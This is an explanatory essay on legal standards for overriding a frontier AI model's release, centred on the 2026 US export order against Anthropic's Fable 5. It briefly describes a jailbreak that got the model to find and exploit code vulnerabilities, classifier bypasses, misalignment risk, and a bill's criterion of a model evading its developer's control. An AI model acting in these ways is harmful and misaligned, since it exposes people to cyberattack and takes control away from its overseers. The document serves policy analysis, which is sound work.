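# When a regulator may override a developer's decision to release a frontier AI model

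## How a model is released and who can stop it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, can write, program and answer technical questions in most fields. A developer releases a model by making it available outside the company, either through an online service or by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Companies also use their models internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, which is usually called internal deployment.

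Until recently, the developer alone decided when a frontier AI model was safe enough to release. Governments and outside auditors now review some of the same evidence, and they will sometimes disagree with the developer. An override is a binding decision by someone other than the developer that blocks, restricts, suspends or reverses a release. The override standard is the set of conditions that must hold before anyone may make such a decision. Disputes about the standard are about how much an outsider must show, and with how much certainty, before overruling the developer.

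Laws pick out frontier models by rough measures of size. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes the two main laws. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with stricter duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for safety duties at 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds identify the companies whose models ought to be checked, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is.

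### From testing to sign-off

The steps before a release are similar across companies. Staff test what the model can do, for instance whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and compare the result with a threshold the company set beforehand. A model over the threshold needs safeguards, such as classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) or checks on who may use it. Staff then estimate the residual risk, which is the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. Finally, executives sign off on the release. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published a framework of this kind by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine stated conditions under which they would halt a deployment.

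The frameworks leave much to judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of internal safety leaders advises on whether that standard has been met, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the release. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*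 (2026).

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the models it offers to the public at that time and the riskier models it uses internally. Its staff describe their tests of each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well these work, and the remaining risk. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. After internal criticism, the draft goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in governing the company, learn of the decision afterwards.

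The board and the Trust have a vote only when a decision to go ahead relies in major part on the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose the same danger. Anthropic calls this argument marginal risk analysis, and both bodies must approve a report when it plays that role. Anthropic can release a model before the next report is due, but it publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.

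Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, is structured like a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers never intended, the staff make their argument in eight numbered claims and state their confidence in words. They judge severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed to be "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it, if it exists, "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Outsiders can dispute these claims, but it is much harder for anyone, inside or outside the company, to say how likely mitigation must be to justify a release.

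Anthropic is more concrete about biological weapons. Its first threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a weapon of catastrophic potential. For such models, the company promises classifiers, vetted access for trusted users, and bug bounties for outsiders who find a way past the safeguards. It also recommends that all developers in the industry make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that test but does not guarantee it. It concedes that companies are not the ideal judges of their own arguments, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

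### The outsiders

Three kinds of outsider may have a say, and their powers differ a good deal.

An independent evaluator tests the model or reviews the developer's risk assessment. Anthropic's policy is to give reviewers a nearly unredacted Risk Report and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on any disagreement with its key claims. Reviewers have no veto, and their comments may arrive weeks after the executives have signed. A full review is compulsory only if the public version has significant redactions and the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes that second condition as a very high bar. The Trust may also ask for a review.

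One such review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Five days later, in a securities filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and usage credits, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development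 amid slowdown calls*. The review was therefore about as independent as private review currently gets. It was published more than three months after the models were in use, so it could inform later decisions, but METR had no means of delaying the release of those models.

An agency can enforce the law, but so far much of that law concerns procedure. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, commit to using external evaluators for each new frontier model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. California requires a large developer to write and publish its own safety framework, and the state can enforce that framework with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

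A company can also write a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California and EU law, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, alleges that Anthropic's own compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a state can enforce less than the company has promised.

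Courts are usually the last to get involved. A government may ask a court to order a developer to stop a release, or a developer may ask it to set aside an agency's order. In either case, judges depend on evidence that other people gathered, often in a hurry.

### What an override can do

A regulator overrides a developer most completely by refusing to approve a release. This is possible only under an approval regime, in which nobody may release a product until a regulator approves it. Under a suspension regime, the developer may go ahead unless the regulator stops it, and the regulator's natural tool is a temporary hold, which allows time for a further test.

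A regulator can also limit who gets access to a model, as developers already do voluntarily. In the reply to Calvin that thezvi reprints, Amodei writes that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners, for work on cyberdefence, until stronger safeguards were ready in June. An agency could order the same restriction, which would burden the developer less than a ban and still let some users benefit. The US government's 2026 order on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, also counts as an override.

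After a release, the remaining options are withdrawal and fines. A fine doesn't directly stop a release. If it works at all, it does so by making the developer more careful beforehand. California's fine is small for that purpose. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

Whether a model can be withdrawn depends on how the developer released it. If customers reach it through a service, the developer can cut off access within hours and change the safeguards at any time. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on their own machines, copy it and pass it on, and an order to the developer will not recover those copies. Classifiers that screened requests on the developer's servers are not part of the file, and a later patch reaches only the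 people who choose to install it. A regulator that wants to prevent anyone from obtaining a model's weights therefore has to override the decision to publish them before release.

### The four parts of an override standard

Whatever form an override takes, the rule that permits it has to settle four things.

- The harm threshold is how grave, likely and near a harm must be before anyone may step in. A lifeguard clears the water for a shark near the swimmers, and leaves people in it when the sea is merely cold.
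- The standard of proof is how confident the decision-maker must be that the condition for stepping in is met. A parent keeps a child home from school on a hunch about a fever, but wants test results before agreeing to an operation.
- The burden of proof is which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. A shopper who has lost the receipt goes home without a refund, even if she did buy the coat there.
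- Deference is giving weight to a judgement because of whose it is, beyond the weight of the reasons behind it. A passenger who dislikes the sound of an engine stays in her seat because the pilot has said that the plane is fit to fly.

The standard of proof is different from the burden of proof, though the two are easily confused. A law might require only modest confidence that a model is dangerous and still put the burden of proof on the regulator, who would then lose without evidence.

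The strictest proposal is a clear-mistake rule, under which the developer's decision stands unless it is so plainly wrong that no competent assessor could have reached it. The jurist James Bradley Thayer proposed a similar test in 1893 for judges reviewing legislation. The rule gives the developer close to the maximum deference and leaves the burden with the regulator, but it does not specify how grave the harm must be. People already disagree about how high to set the bar. Amodei says he has argued publicly for a government power to block releases, while Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to create "an enormously high bar" for using such a power.

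### The disputed release

The following case is invented. It is deliberately undramatic, because the hard decisions are likely to be of this kind.

A developer has finished a new frontier model and plans to offer it through its own service. Its staff have tested the model, added safeguards and rated the residual risk of biological misuse as low. An independent evaluator gets two weeks of access and finds one way past the safeguards. The developer patches it, but release is in five days and nobody outside the company has time to test the patch. No one has shown that the model has caused, or will cause, any harm.

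Two weeks is ten business days, half of what the EU's Code recommends. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes bug bounties on the company's biological-weapons classifiers that ran for nearly five months, from 20 April to 11 September. Finding one bypass in a short search is poor evidence that there are no others. Still, the developer can fairly reply that the process is supposed to work this way. In safeguard plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) expected new bypasses and proposed to patch them rapidly, then retrain the classifiers and test them against the newly discovered patterns.

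There has been no time to test the patch, so nobody outside the developer knows whether it closes the whole route or blocks only the wording that the evaluator used. A few more weeks of testing might settle this. In the meantime, a regulator could delay the release, limit it to vetted customers, or allow it and monitor the results. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the release waits until the patch has been tested, whereas if the regulator bears it, the model is released on the fifth day unless somebody can show that the patch fails.

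## How the US government restricted frontier models in 2026

The US government restricted access to several frontier models in 2026, although Congress has not passed a statute for blocking a model's release. Officials used private pressure, requests and, in June, an order under export law.

### The refusal over Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that run critical infrastructure, and had no plans for a public release. Later that month it proposed adding roughly 70 more. Administration officials told the company they opposed this, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. An official, also unnamed, confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg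 (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*).

Officials cited security, and they had some grounds for doing so. Bloomberg had found that a small group in a private online forum accessed Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Some officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without hampering the government's own use of the model. A large customer might well raise that objection, but it is unrelated to the model's safety.

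Neither news organisation reported a binding order, so the refusal was not an override in the strict sense. Still, Anthropic had reason to heed it. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The two sides were in court over the designation while they discussed Mythos.

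### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier AI in May. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS reported. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The comparison suggested that models would need government approval before release, as drugs need the FDA's approval before they can be sold in the United States.

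On 2 June, Trump signed a much milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer that took part could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials. The White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

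Section 3(c) of the order, which developers had most reason to welcome, provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump declined to create a licensing power, but he did not forbid agencies to use powers they already had, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order against the government in court, so developers could rely on section 3(c) only as a statement of policy.

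### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in The Straits Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

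Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and that evening it shut off both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Mondaq's *License To Model*, a law-firm article, gives the same figure as fact. Anthropic has said only that the order took effect immediately.

#### The evidence

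The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics.

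Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives more detail about the jailbreak and makes it sound a little worse. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic ran the same tasks on Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, these models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could also reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

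Anthropic's explanation depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that might be for attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak only unlocks requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as minor and said that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. According to the Atlantic Council, more than one hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

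These comparisons are good evidence of what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, but weaker evidence of what it might have done for someone who took the technique further. On that point, the public has Anthropic's judgement of its own product, which was that the jailbreak was narrow.

#### The government's reasons

Officials gave reasons for the controls, mostly anonymously. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary on the order in Transformer, reports that one official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. It also cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. According to the Atlantic Council, a White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort, used only after hours of "begging" Anthropic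 to cooperate. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust.

In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government discovered that someone had jailbroken it, and that the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic does not mention a request to pull back the model in its statements of 12 and 30 June, and in the first it called the affair a misunderstanding.

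The real reason matters because each possible reason implies a different way to end the restriction. If it was the jailbreak, Anthropic needed to fix that. If the government needed time to protect its own systems, fixing the jailbreak would not have been enough. If it was Anthropic's attitude, the company had to become more cooperative, however well its classifiers worked.

### How access returned

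Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

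By then Anthropic was working with the government on a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

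Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. His letter said Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity (DW; Atlantic Council). Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also wrote on X that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is hard to read as a technical finding.

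Anthropic also promised in its own post to give designated government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, so that the partners can run their own tests before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research.

Mythos 5 returned on different terms. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that it was still limited to approved US institutions in July, although the formal controls on it had ended. An agreement had replaced the order restricting it. The Commerce Department never published any of this in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where it explains many of its other export restrictions.

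### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Albergotti and Smith (2026) noted in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on 26 June, the same day the government cleared Mythos 5 for some US companies. The administration had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at first, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

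Mondaq quotes a launch statement from that day without naming the developer. The company said it had previewed its models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called the limited release a "short-term step" that would lead to wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

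This may have been customer-by-customer approval, as several accounts describe it, but the public evidence does not establish that. A developer can share a list of partners without asking anyone to approve it. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. A White House official, also unnamed, responded that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

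As with the Mythos preview in April, officials got a narrower release without issuing an order. But by late June every developer had seen what could happen to a company that refused, so OpenAI was under some pressure to agree, though it could still have said no.

### What standard the government applied

The government published no override standard for any of these cases. Something can be inferred from what it did, at least for Fable 5.

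Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mondaq sets out. One allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. These provisions identify a kind of harm without specifying how likely or damaging an attack must be to meet the threshold, or how much a model must add to what attackers can already do with other models. Anthropic conceded on 30 June that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

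Nobody has published a standard of proof for restricting a model. If Anthropic's account is right, a single report of a narrow jailbreak was enough, and officials did not have to put their evidence in writing. They may have had classified evidence or tests of their own, but the company could not answer material it had not seen.

Lutnick's letter shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. Before 12 June, developers worked under what amounted to a suspension regime, in which they could release a model unless the government stopped them. The letter created an approval regime for two models, both from Anthropic. The company had to apply for a licence and wait, and Fable 5 would stay unavailable if the evidence was inconclusive.

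Officials showed Anthropic very little deference on 12 June. Its staff thought the jailbreak was minor, but the government overruled them, even though, by the company's account, the government had joined Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms in testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. Yet the settlement of 30 June depends heavily on Anthropic, which built the new classifier and agreed to look for risks and report them. Officials seem to have been willing to rely on the company's work once CAISI had checked it and the company had agreed to cooperate.

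The developer in the disputed release also has a known bypass, in its case for biological misuse, and a patch that no outsider has tested. It could not tell from the Fable 5 case whether officials would stop the release, or what further test result would change their minds, so its safest course would be to ask them.

### The case for the order and the case against it

The best defence of the order starts with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5, which the company says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. Within three days of Fable 5's release, officials learned that researchers had bypassed some of those safeguards, despite all the testing before launch. Nobody could be certain that evening how widely the technique would work, and a very large number of people already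 had access to the model.

If the officials are right that they asked for a pause and Anthropic refused, they had to choose between an imperfect legal tool and the company's assurance, and they could reverse their choice. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could switch it back on without lasting damage to the product, whereas nobody could undo a serious cyberattack. A short delay was also useful if government systems needed protecting, since on 2 June Trump had told the agencies in charge of defence and national security networks to make protecting them a priority within 30 days. Even Mondaq, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the risk of foreign military intelligence using these models has a factual basis in the public record.

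The critics' best argument is that the government treated similar cases differently. If the behaviour in the Amazon report was dangerous enough to justify a shutdown, it was also dangerous in GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which officials left on the market. Using export law made the inconsistency worse, because Lutnick's order restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a foreign adversary could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7. Transformer argues that the government wanted to block the model for everybody and knew that the order would do so. If that is right, the order makes more sense as a safety measure, but officials used export law for something it was not designed to do.

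The order's legal basis was unusual. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had introduced the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that they thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

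The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models, and had criticised the company for its political ties and for hiring former Biden officials. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but an unexplained order against Anthropic deserved more suspicion than usual. The government could have addressed that suspicion by publishing its reasons.

On the public record, a hold of a few days seems defensible, but a total of 18 days is much harder to defend. Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could do the same thing, and CAISI was well placed to check. If CAISI had found that they couldn't, the government could have said so without explaining the technique. The government disclosed no specific threat. The order may have been prudent when Lutnick signed it, but it was arbitrary in the sense that nobody outside the government could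 say which facts would have led to a different decision.

### Export controls as a standing threat

Officials have since presented the episode as a precedent. Michael gave The Information his October interview, published in *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, the day after the first full meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. He is a vice chair of the task force, and his duties there include the government's relationship with the developers. A White House official had already suggested using export controls to apply pressure. Michael agreed, according to Stan, that the government could properly use them to discipline developers, and he said it could also use other means, such as Justice Department enforcement. He said the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue", but did not explain what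 would count as a real issue.

According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), the administration had still not published the voluntary framework by 13 October, ten weeks after the deadline in Trump's order. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, which section 3(c) had disclaimed. In July, the Atlantic Council had urged the government to publish its criteria and Congress to write them into law.

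The Commerce Department did publish a rule on remote access in November, but it applies to computing power rather than models. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), by the department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced restrictions on the remote use of advanced chips and servers. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the rule took effect on 19 November and covers certain overseas data centres that serve companies based in China and other restricted places. In guidance of 1 December, the bureau told some operators that they need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

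As of December 2026, the operator of an overseas data centre can look up which services need a licence and by what date. But for an American developer about to release a model, the most detailed public guide is still what happened with Fable 5.

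## How grave, likely and near a harm must be

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in June, he relied partly on a rule about "unacceptable risk" and never explained how much risk he would have accepted. Legislators have tried to be more precise. They can set conditions on a harm's gravity (how much damage it would do), its probability (how likely it is if the release goes ahead) and its imminence (how soon it would happen).

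A law that requires a very grave harm but accepts a low probability of it can cover one release and miss another that is expected to kill more people. Suppose that releasing one model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is ten. Suppose also that a rival's model is certain to contribute to a single accident that kills 40. The expected number of deaths is four times higher for the rival's model, but a law that applies only to incidents with more than 50 deaths would not cover it.

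Imminence matters because it affects what people can still do before the harm occurs, not because it makes the harm worse. A death next year is as bad as a death next week. Much of the disagreement over the American bills is about whether people can do anything once a model has been released.

### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of comparable severity.

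The bill set no probability threshold and didn't require the harm to be near. Its term "unreasonable" comes from the law of negligence, in which judges weigh a risk against the burden of avoiding it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. A small probability of harm can therefore be unreasonable if the loss would be enormous or the precaution is easy to take. But a developer can't be sure before a release whether a judge will later find the risk unreasonable.

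New York's legislature used the same test in the first version of its RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed this ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

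### The European Union's test

The European Commission already has the power that California and New York gave up. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model for systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the developer, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026.

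The main test in Article 93 is whether an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". This test applies to requests to reduce a risk, but the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, the Commission needs less justification to recall a model than to ask for better safeguards. It would struggle to defend that reading in court, because EU law requires authorities to go no further than necessary, and a recall goes much further than a request for better safeguards.

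The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the European market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm can be years away. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this with the American bills, which generally start at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, even if no one dies.

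A "substantiated" concern must rest on evidence that a model is dangerous, but that evidence need not show when someone will be hurt. This is the most usable threshold now in law for a regulator facing an uncertain risk, but it also leaves a developer most dependent on the regulator's good judgment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, with four cosponsors from both parties. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill is the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier.

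Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The meaning of that phrase depends on two definitions read together.

A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

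- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk only as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is looser than it looks, because the risk must be present or impending but the harm need not be. If a company releases a model today that terrorists could use next year, the harm is a year away but the risk arguably exists today. On this reading, almost every catastrophic risk from a model in use is imminent. A developer would reply that Congress must have added "imminent" for a reason, and judges are usually receptive to that argument. The sponsors could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence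 to the bill.

How likely a harm must be is equally unclear. "Material" presumably rules out far-fetched dangers, but one official might read it as a one-in-ten chance and another as one in ten thousand.

The bill is more carefully drafted on what a model adds to existing dangers, which was the main technical dispute over Fable 5. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models include the general-purpose models of Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic could not have relied on this exclusion by showing that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. It would have had to show that they appeared in something like a manual or a public database. It could still have argued that help with a cyber weapon is "publicly available" if rival models give it to anyone who asks. Congress would be leaving the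 Secretary and the courts to decide whether that counts.

#### How an emergency order would run

Under the bill, the Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent and catastrophic. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance promptly afterwards.

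The order must describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", set out the restrictions and state what would end them. If the developer could take corrective action to remove the danger, the order must describe that action too. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, uses or means of access, or to the time when a particular safeguard is missing, rather than shut down the whole model.

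A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses a week after that decision, so a developer that asks for a hearing on the day it receives the order would wait at most 37 days, unless a final order follows. The Secretary can't restart these time limits by issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

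To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a full finding and give its factual basis and main reasons in writing. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must also apply them in a technical assessment. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary must lift any order once its stated conditions are met or the risk is no longer imminent, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. A company that violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

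Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was and what would end the restrictions on Fable 5, which would have been the most important improvement on the actual order. The public might still have learned little more than it did. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, well within the limit for a provisional order. If a provisional order simply lapses, only the developer and several congressional committees are sure to see it.

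The rules would also be easier to avoid than they appear. Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official with different grounds would not need it. Lutnick's stated concern in June was foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same concern. An official could even call a risk catastrophic but distant and act under another law that doesn't mention imminence.

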